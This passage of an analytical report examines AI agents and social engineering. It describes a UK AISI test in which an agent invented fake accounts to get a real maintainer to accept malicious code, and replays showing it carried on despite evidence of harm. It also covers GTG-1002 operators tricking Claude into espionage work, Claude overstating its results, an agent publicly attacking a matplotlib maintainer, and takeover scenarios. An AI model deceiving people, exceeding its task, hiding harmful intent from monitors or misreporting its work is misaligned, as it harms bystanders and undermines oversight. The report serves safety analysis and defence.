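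Agents don't always need to manipulate a person. When OpenAI's agents obtained test answers from the AI platform Hugging Face that same month, they relied mainly on technical steps. The Indian Express describes them as exploiting vulnerabilities in their test environment.

None of the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned behaviour obtained the flag, according to a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that summarises the institute's technical report. The commenter also says that one agent signed off in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer, which would mean that it adapted its messages to the recipient. A blog comment is weak evidence for either claim.

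The maintainer's refusal was a success for ordinary code review, but UK AISI does not find it very reassuring. It writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A maintainer who was tired, or who mistook the second account for an independent reviewer, might have decided differently.

### What "unprompted" means here

Scientific American reports that the institute called the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Infobae, the company had never seen such conduct in its internal evaluations.

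The institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute says such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models trained to behave well. That was a reasonable assumption for earlier models, but the institute concedes that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as the models improved.

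The test also pushed the agent towards extreme solutions. It was a hacking exercise with the filters off, and the faulty instructions left the agent with no legitimate way to finish. The institute thinks that nearly impossible tasks lead models to use more transgressive methods. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the information it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so correcting the instructions would not fully solve the problem.

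"Unprompted" accurately describes the agent's choice of social engineering, but it is less accurate for the attack itself, because the institute had asked the agent to break into a simulated network. The agent extended that task to deceiving strangers.

Public accounts disagree about whether the deception was deliberate. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told The Indian Express that the models "took deliberate, deceptive actions". The Decoder summarises the institute as finding that the deception "wasn't intentional", but the institute had written only that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. Presenting two accounts as independent of each other served no purpose except to make a reader believe something false, so in that sense the deception was planned. This does not show whether the agent thought the reader was a real person.

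### Did the agent take the maintainer for a real person?

The agent's reasoning was inconsistent about whether its actions had real consequences. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Early on, the agent rejected one method because it would cause real-world harm. It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, eventually wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and carried on with the attack. Infobae reports that the agent's reasoning also treated the project's maintainers as part of the simulation while describing other users in the same conversation as real people.

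In August the institute called this a mixed picture and said it could not be certain what the agent had understood. Its later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tried to settle the question by experiment. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software replaces the record from time to time with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers edited the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious change and let the model resume. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so the replays could not harm anyone.

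The agent's original summary already referred to real people with words like "persona" and "sim", so its mistaken assumption was in the notes that every later step started from. The researchers first replaced this wording with neutral language. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

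With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not correctly said, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it resume the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. "Continued" here includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

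The agent often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common one relied on a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is normal for human developers. Another was that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but the agent had found it by searching for projects that did. A few arguments were circular, such as the claim that the attack must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger.

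All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been bad at judging the evidence, we would expect some mistakes in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these mistakes. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", or reasoning that drifts towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks is the cause, but say their evidence is indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. Their analysis also relies heavily on what the models write about themselves, which nobody can fully verify.

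When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. According to Infobae, the 83% fell to 13% when the model's notes included a warning, before the attack began, that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that the model treated the plan as already approved in its own progress notes.

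In both sets of replays, facts about the victim had little effect once the agent had committed to the plan. They had a large effect at an earlier stage in Anthropic's tests, and an outright prohibition had a large effect even at a late stage in the institute's. The two organisations used different set-ups, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the practical advice is to state the limits before the agent starts, which takes little effort.

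Some press reports confuse the replays with the incident. Constantin writes that Mythos 5 kept attacking "even after it was told its targets were real". That finding comes from later replays in which the researchers edited the model's notes and no real maintainer was involved. In July, the agent's information came from public objections to its code and its own observations.

Whether the agent believed the maintainer was a real person made no difference to the maintainer, but it matters for supervising agents. A person or program that monitors an agent's reasoning for harmful intent may find only a statement that the targets are simulated. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed another incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason.

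### Other models in simulated tests

The July incident shows that an agent can choose social engineering, but gives little evidence of how common the choice is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each gave a model a clearly defined target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model went after somebody outside the test. They divided the behaviour into five stages, from investigating a third party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. The intermediate stages include creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer.

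The table shows the share of runs in which each model attempted delivery, and the main reason in the models' written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
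| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it anticipated practical obstacles in its reasoning. It might attempt delivery where an attack is easier, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because that model reached its text limit before finishing most of its runs.

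For some models, delivery was more frequent than influencing a human reviewer, so in some runs the agent submitted its code without first trying to win over a reviewer. In July, too, the agent submitted its code before it invented the endorsements. In these cases, an agent may add manipulation when a person stands in the way, and a defender can't count on seeing it before the agent submits its code.

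The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the institute and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. The institute says it can't tell. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to its instructions and limits. The newer models did so much more often, and a model that suspects such a test may behave well for that reason. Their improvement in replays and simulations is therefore weak evidence of how they would act in a real project.

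In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may be more cautious when it believes the situation is real. Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real, so the researchers recommend that evaluators not dismiss bad behaviour just because a model wrote that nothing was real.

### What changed afterwards

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. On 1 October, the institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most evaluations. It had tightened control over internet access, and anyone who wants to give an agent access now has to justify it. It had also introduced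 monitoring during evaluations and reassessed how it designs the tests. The institute had also promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route, which would catch the kind of mistake it made in July.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, so these controls would still be needed with better-behaved models. This seems right given the replays, in which Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful when asked and carried it out anyway.

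The new controls protect outsiders from the institute's agents, but not from agents run by others. The institute recommends that everyone else use basic security and be cautious with code from strangers, as the maintainer was.

### Two precedents: XZ Utils and matplotlib

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had put it there, after starting to contribute useful work to the project in late 2021, when a volunteer, Lasse Collin, was maintaining it almost alone. In 2022 several other accounts complained that the project moved too slowly and urged Collin to share control. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility,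 including the right to publish new versions.

Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, or proved that the same people ran the complaining accounts. But those accounts did little else, and their pressure helped Jia Tan, so most analysts think the accounts and Jia Tan belonged to one operation run by people.

The July agent used a similar method, surrounding a real maintainer with invented people to make a decision look reasonable. The main difference was time. Jia Tan spent about two years earning trust through real work, and by the end could add the backdoor without anyone's approval. In the report's terms, the human step at XZ Utils was a privilege escalation, after which the attacker didn't have to deceive Collin again over each change. The agent had 34.5 hours, offered the project nothing of value and needed the maintainer to approve the change that contained the malicious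 code, which a careful reviewer could catch. Collin would have had to see through a colleague whose earlier work was good, and the backdoor was discovered only because of a technical side effect.

The July test doesn't show that agents are limited to crude, hurried attempts. The institute's agent worked within a fixed allowance, and the record includes no test of whether a model could keep up a false identity for two years. The replays suggest that a model can stick to a mistaken plan for a long time, but earning a colleague's trust is a different skill.

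The matplotlib incident of February 2026 is closer in one respect, since it involved an AI agent. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers, rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI, but the project still did not accept the change.

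The institute's agent relied mainly on deception, while that agent used pressure and did not hide that it was an AI. The code it proposed appears to have been harmless, so accepting it would not obviously have been unsafe. The article is therefore a doubtful case of social engineering as defined here, though a maintainer who gave in to avoid public criticism would have let an outsider's pressure override the project's rules. It is also unclear how much the person who ran the agent shaped its behaviour. The institute gave the instructions in the July test and has described them, so that test is better evidence that an agent can turn to manipulation on its own.

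Obsolete calls the July events the first reported cases of AI systems using social engineering on their own. If social engineering includes pressure as well as deception, the attack on Shambaugh five months before is arguably an earlier case. Both times, an agent proposed a change to open-source software, a volunteer refused it, and the agent then targeted the volunteer.

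## Where attackers use AI across the stages: 832 banned accounts and the GTG-1002 campaign

In the UK AISI test, an agent decided by itself to deceive a stranger. The attackers in Anthropic's records, by contrast, mostly set their own goals and used the company's model, Claude, for parts of the work, so the records give some idea of which stages people hand over to AI. Anthropic has published a study of 832 accounts it banned and a report on one espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002.

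### How Anthropic selected and scored the accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The study covers only the banned accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. The team summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, across all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

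An observation shows only that somebody used Claude for a technique, not that the technique worked or that anyone tried it on a victim.

The 832 banned accounts don't include attackers whom Anthropic never caught, who may be more careful, or those who used only other companies' models. They probably also leave out many fraudsters, because Anthropic could have banned them under other parts of its policy. Fraud consists largely of manipulating people, so this gap matters more for the steps that target people than for the technical ones.

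Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the person's intent was, their technical skill, any intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could help with the harm and how the person reached it. Tools that can act automatically score highest.
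- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors. Suppose an account gets 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, because investigators know of no victim. Multiplying these scores gives zero, while adding them gives 50. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want to notice anyone who has built working malware but hasn't yet used it. The drawback is that the total measures how much a case should worry Anthropic, not the chance that an attack will succeed.

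Claude graded each person's technical skill from their prompts and tool use, so a model rated part of the evidence about its own misuse. When the team removed the skill grade, the order of the accounts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that Claude's grading doesn't drive the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking's other components are accurate. The impact score also relies partly on automated classifiers, and Guru and colleagues report no check by outside reviewers.

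The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards riskier work, but they accept that some of the rise may have come from Anthropic getting better at recognising serious attackers.

### Early stages and late stages

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare tools or to hide them. The table shows the share that used it for each purpose.

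| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique under Defense Evasion | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities (T1587), mostly writing malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Taking data from a local system (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Impairing security tools (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, while 560 used it to write malicious software. The late stages are even smaller as a share of all observations. Exfiltration and impact each make up 2.8%, privilege escalation 2.4% and lateral movement 0.7%.

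The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall average, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. The scoring method may explain part of this result. An attacker who moves between a victim's systems has probably caused more harm than one who is still writing code, and so would score higher on impact. Guru and colleagues also say that techniques such as lateral movement carry the most weight per actor in their scoring.

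The number of techniques is a poor guide to danger, since it correlates with the risk score at only 0.27 and so accounts for about 7% of the variation. The number also varies only modestly with skill. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's short summary of the study. The gap may be small because Claude supplies the knowledge that less skilled people lack, or because the least skilled asked for help with many things and completed few of them.

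### Phishing fell, but human steps may not have

Between the first and second halves of the study, observations of phishing fell by 8.6%, while use of Claude rose by 8.9% for finding accounts inside a victim's systems and by 6.2% for automated exfiltration. In its short summary, Anthropic treats the fall in phishing and the rise in account discovery as a sign that attackers are applying AI later in their attacks. But the full study calls the shift "subtle" and reports that the concentration on early stages remained stable over the year.

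The size of the fall is also hard to judge, because Guru and colleagues don't give the starting share of accounts that used Claude for phishing, or say clearly whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. If the share had started at 30%, a relative fall of 8.6% would bring it to about 27%, and a fall of 8.6 percentage points to about 21%.

Whichever it was, the figure describes only what banned accounts did with Claude. Anthropic's data doesn't capture attackers who write deceptive emails by hand, use another company's model or phone a help desk. The figure could have fallen by the same amount even if attackers sent more phishing messages in the second half of the study. They might also have stopped asking Claude because it refused more often.

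The labels also hide steps that involve manipulating people. If somebody uses Claude to write a program that a victim must be tricked into opening, that is classified as developing capabilities. Version 18 had no general entry for social engineering, and any impersonation would probably have been counted under Defense Evasion, the study's largest category.

The calls to Salesforce customers show how much this could matter. Nothing suggests that the group behind them used Claude, but if it had used Claude to write its programs, an analyst working from its account would have recorded software development and automated exfiltration and would have missed the phone calls, without which the programs had nothing to collect.

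Guru and colleagues also found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used Claude for targeted phishing about equally often. This makes phishing a poor way to identify dangerous attackers, but their attacks could still depend on it.

Among the people Anthropic caught, the use of AI to manipulate people did not grow along with its use inside networks. We can't tell from the data how many of their attacks required deceiving someone.

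### GTG-1002: what the AI did and where people decided

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group without setting out the evidence. MITRE's later entry describes the group more cautiously, as likely linked to China.

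The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it mostly to publicly available security tools. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The table shows who did what.

| Phase | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems and looked for weaknesses at several targets at once | Gave general direction |
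| Exploitation | Found a flaw, wrote code for it and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected logins and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value | Approved what to take out |
| Documentation | Kept records throughout | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

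In Anthropic's example of exploitation, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of data collection, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic's estimate measures only the amount of work, and a short approval can matter more than hours of scanning. The people decided whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal.

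They also had a practical reason to keep checking, because Claude often overstated its results. It sometimes claimed to have logins that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This was in 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

The attackers themselves gave these approvals, so the approvals are not human steps in the sense that applies to Twitter or Bybit. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes anyone at a target being deceived, pressured or recruited. In the break-in they describe most fully, the AI got in through a flaw in a public web server and then used logins it found inside. On this evidence, GTG-1002 was a technical intrusion throughout, unlike the interleaved attacks on Twitter and Bybit. The evidence is incomplete, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude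 and would have missed an operator phoning an employee or buying a password.

Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles. They conclude that the group was dangerous because its framework linked the steps and let the AI choose the next one, which a count of techniques does not capture.

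That conclusion is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it. The score also depends on intelligence about the actor and on impact, and a state-sponsored group that had broken into government agencies would have scored high on both without any AI autonomy. The operation's pace is better evidence, because it peaked at several actions per second, faster than any human team can type.

A list of techniques also depends on who compiles it. MITRE's entry for the campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques but leaves out three that Guru and colleagues name: remote logins over SSH, the exploitation of remote services and the packing of collected data. ATT&CK files the first two under Lateral Movement. MITRE lists no techniques from that tactic, although its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. MITRE cites the November 2025 report for the techniques it lists, so the difference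 may come from details that Anthropic published later.

### Does deceiving an AI system count as social engineering?

The GTG-1002 operators misled Claude by presenting its work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model (the quotation marks are Anthropic's).

Standard definitions exclude it. MITRE's definition refers to "users" and to victims' emotions. *Manipulate Human Behavior*, an entry in MITRE's separate catalogue of attack patterns, defines such attacks by their use of human psychological tendencies. A staged model that follows these definitions has no manipulation of people to record in GTG-1002.

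Still, the resemblance is close. Suppose a burglar tells a locksmith that he has lost the key to his own house, and the locksmith opens a neighbour's door. The locksmith has no access to the house, but he supplies a skill that he would have withheld if he had known the truth. Similarly, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, and the operators got Claude to do it by lying about its purpose. Whether Claude believed the lie as a person would makes little practical difference, because the lie got them the help either way.

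One reason to distinguish deceiving a model from deceiving people is that they call for different defences. The organisations under attack had no part in the conversation with Claude, so staff training would not have helped them. The company that runs the model has to respond, and it can change its safeguards for every user at once. But a deception that works on a model once will probably work again until somebody notices it. In GTG-1002, the sustained activity led to detection only after the campaign was under way.

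The attack probably did not depend on the deception either. The operators might have turned to another company's model, or to one whose developer had not trained it to refuse. They would have lost time and perhaps some quality.

Where an AI system works also affects what attackers gain by deceiving it. Claude worked for the attackers and had no rights in the targets' networks, so deceiving it gave them labour. In ATT&CK this comes closest to Resource Development, the column for preparing an attack, and MITRE lists the group's use of Claude as obtaining a capability. But if a company lets an AI assistant reset employees' passwords and an outsider tricks it into resetting one, the attacker gets what the callers got from help desks, at the same point in the attack. The agent in the UK AISI test tried something similar when it planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

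Analysts would do best to record the deception of an AI system as a separate step and note whether the system belongs to the attacker or the target. Calling it social engineering could lead a company to train its staff when it ought to limit what its assistant can do. But analysts who leave it out will miss a step that may become more common as companies give AI systems more permissions.

MITRE has begun to cover the manipulation of AI systems in two places. Its ATLAS catalogue, which is separate from ATT&CK, covers the ways adversaries target, manipulate or exploit AI systems, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. ATT&CK added an entry on prompt injection in version 20, according to Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an AI system will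 read, and the system follows them. The entry covers attacks on a target's own AI tools better than it covers GTG-1002, where the model's own users misled it. MITRE mentions in its description of that campaign that Claude was misled, but gives this no technique number.

### Does ATT&CK lack entries for orchestration?

All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study matched an existing ATT&CK entry. This doesn't show that ATT&CK covers everything the attackers did, because the team was looking for ATT&CK techniques and could not record behaviour without an entry. Guru and colleagues say that the catalogue has no entries for AI running a whole attack, for its decisions about where to go next, or for actions it takes without a person. They propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic was discussing the matter with MITRE in June.

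They based this claim on version 18, but by the time they published it, MITRE had already released version 19, which included new entries on AI. According to Hermes Codex, a website that analysed the release, the new entries include Query Public AI Services (T1682), for attackers who use public AI models for research and planning, and Generate Content (T1683), for producing text, sound or video. MITRE also added GTG-1002 as a campaign.

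Even with the additions, technique numbers don't show how independently the AI acted. In MITRE's entry for GTG-1002, Generate Content refers to the reports Claude wrote about its own progress, and the AI's independence appears only in the wording of some rows, such as one that mentions collecting data "without human direction". An analyst who compared campaigns by technique number would see an ordinary mixture of scanning, stolen logins and database searches.

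Version 20 may have changed this. MITRE says the release adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", and Rees counts nine additions, which matches the growth in the totals (five techniques and four sub-techniques). The additions could include an entry for orchestration, but MITRE does not mention one in its summary. Anyone repeating the claim from June should first check the live catalogue.

It is also reasonable to argue that ATT&CK is not missing an entry. Hermes Codex reports MITRE's view that AI changes the scale and tooling of attacks but not the attackers' aims. ATT&CK has never recorded who decided on the next step in an ordinary intrusion, so it has no technique number for a human team leader either. Orchestration connects the steps, so it fits oddly in a catalogue of separate steps.

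On balance, an entry seems useful because AI orchestration leaves signs that defenders can use, such as actions too fast for a person. MITRE includes detection advice in its entries, so it could explain there how to use these signs. Anthropic says it is developing its own detection signals for this kind of activity.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The Mexican campaign that MITRE added in version 20 is presumably the one Gambit Security described on 10 April 2026. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit found from recovered forensic material that a single attacker used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

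Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports the theft of 195 million citizen records, about 150 gigabytes. Gambit counts nine victim organisations, while ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* counts at least ten, including a financial institution, and says that the attacker began with the federal tax authority.

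The attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts to analyse weaknesses, write attack scripts and produce reports, and used GPT-4.1 to help analyse the stolen data. SOCRadar, a security company, lists the stages as initial access, running code remotely, lateral movement, abuse of logins, study of internal systems and large-scale exfiltration. But the attacker also used manual techniques, and it is unclear from these accounts how far the AI chose its own next steps, so they don't justify citing the case as a second GTG-1002.

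None of these accounts describes a deceived or recruited employee. But SOCRadar reports that the attacker built a system for forging official tax certificates from real government data. A forged certificate is useful only if somebody accepts it as genuine, so the attacker could later have used the stolen data to deceive people outside the agencies. SOCRadar doesn't report that anyone used a forged certificate.

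The security company Trend Micro also found two campaigns that used AI agents against governments and financial organisations in Latin America, the first beginning in late 2025. It thinks two separate groups were responsible, one working in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced servers that attackers set up in February 2026, apparently to target Mexican federal agencies. This activity may overlap with the case Gambit described, so it shouldn't be counted as a separate attack without further evidence.

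The Mexican case also shows a limit of Anthropic's data. Anthropic could have seen the scripts that the attacker wrote with Claude, but not the analysis of stolen records done with GPT-4.1. If the 832 accounts include others who divided their work this way, the study understates how much they used AI in the stages they gave to another company's model. That could apply equally to the late stages and to the writing of deceptive messages.

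## Persuasion, cyber and weapons as separate routes: who divides them, and two takeover scenarios read step by step

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can reconstruct one from logs and court papers, as investigators did with the Twitter and Bybit attacks. The division into persuasion, cyber and weapons routes draws on published lists of dangerous capabilities, and accounts of how the steps might fit together come from invented scenarios.

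A list that puts persuasion and cyber on separate lines may be dividing capabilities, so that evaluators can measure each one, or defences, so that each danger has its own safeguards. It may also be dividing scenarios, which would mean that a takeover could succeed by persuasion or by hacking, with little need for the other. Only a division of scenarios is a claim about how a takeover would happen. Evaluators can measure persuasion and hacking separately even if a takeover would need both.

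### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an influential list of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains what each is for. An AI could use intelligence amplification to improve itself and strategizing to overcome opposition. Social manipulation would win it support and help it escape human control. Hacking would get it hardware, money and infrastructure, and could also help it escape. Technology research would give it military force and surveillance, and economic productivity would bring in money.

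Bostrom's list has no separate entry for weapons, because an AI would get them from technology research. The listed capabilities also overlap in purpose, since an AI could escape by manipulating people or by hacking, and could get money by hacking or by doing business. In a staged attack model, each pair would be alternative ways to complete one step. The list therefore separates capabilities without specifying which ones an AI would use, or in what order. His takeover scenario, in the same chapter, has an AI prepare in secret and then strike openly, using several abilities.

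One superpower might also lead to another. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an AI extremely skilled at social manipulation could get human researchers to help it improve itself. An AI no more persuasive than an ordinary person might get the same help if it had enough money, which it could obtain by hacking.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and keeps social engineering

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, in December 2023. It planned to track catastrophic risk by evaluating models in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes the highest threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

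The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability now has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

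OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without saying which of them it fails. Its reference to the definition of severe harm suggests that the failed criterion is severity. It also argues that many problems of AI persuasion need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It now handles them outside the framework, through the rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse listed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

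The blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI isn't excused from acting just because society also needs to act. The objection seems right for a model at the old threshold. Anyone who could persuade almost anybody to act against their own interest could presumably get a password out of almost any help desk, and the harm would be counted under cybersecurity. The objection is less convincing for present-day influence campaigns, whose harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

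Manipulation still appears in OpenAI's framework, in a second list of research categories that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". OpenAI therefore no longer measures persuasion as a danger in itself but counts it as something an autonomous attacker may have to do along the way. Of all these lists, this one comes closest to describing an interleaved attack.

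OpenAI divides defences differently from capabilities. For a given danger, it considers safeguards against malicious users, such as refusals, usage monitoring and access checks. It also considers safeguards, such as oversight of a model's actions and limits on its permissions, against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own. A critic points out in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a wider rule, a report on such safeguards for any model with high capabilities in any tracked category, but only as a potential response.

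OpenAI is changing its framework again. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company began the rewrite after its model Astra came near the critical threshold for cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes safeguards based on monitoring, alignment and security, none of which is specific to one route. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, arranges defences by stage rather than by route: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the finished rewrite by that date, so it is unclear whether persuasion will return as a category.

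OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a different list, with risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says it wrote this document around specific regulatory obligations. The company leaves manipulation out when it applies its own criteria and includes it when it writes for regulators. That is a good reason not to treat either list as a finding about how takeovers work.

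### Google DeepMind's threshold and who does the manipulating

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, in the third version of its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

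The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, calls this threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. It recommends security level 2+ to protect against theft of the model, the same level as for CBRN and cyber. Google DeepMind argues that stricter measures would hold back innovation too much, because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI used similar reasoning to drop the category rather than limit the precautions.

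The threshold applies to misuse, meaning harm that people cause with a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes two broad types of risk. Manipulation, cyber and CBRN fall under misuse, while misalignment and automated AI research form a separate type. A model's ability to deceive its own developers to escape their control would come under stealth, which Google DeepMind defines as getting around basic oversight. The deception that matters most in a takeover scenario is therefore outside the harmful manipulation category.

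Google DeepMind does divide scenarios to some extent, reporting specific ones for each of its four domains. It sets each threshold by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. But it also says that risk assessment has to consider abilities such as reasoning and tool use that cut across the domains, and that automated AI research could raise the risk on several paths at once, so a scenario need not stay within its domain.

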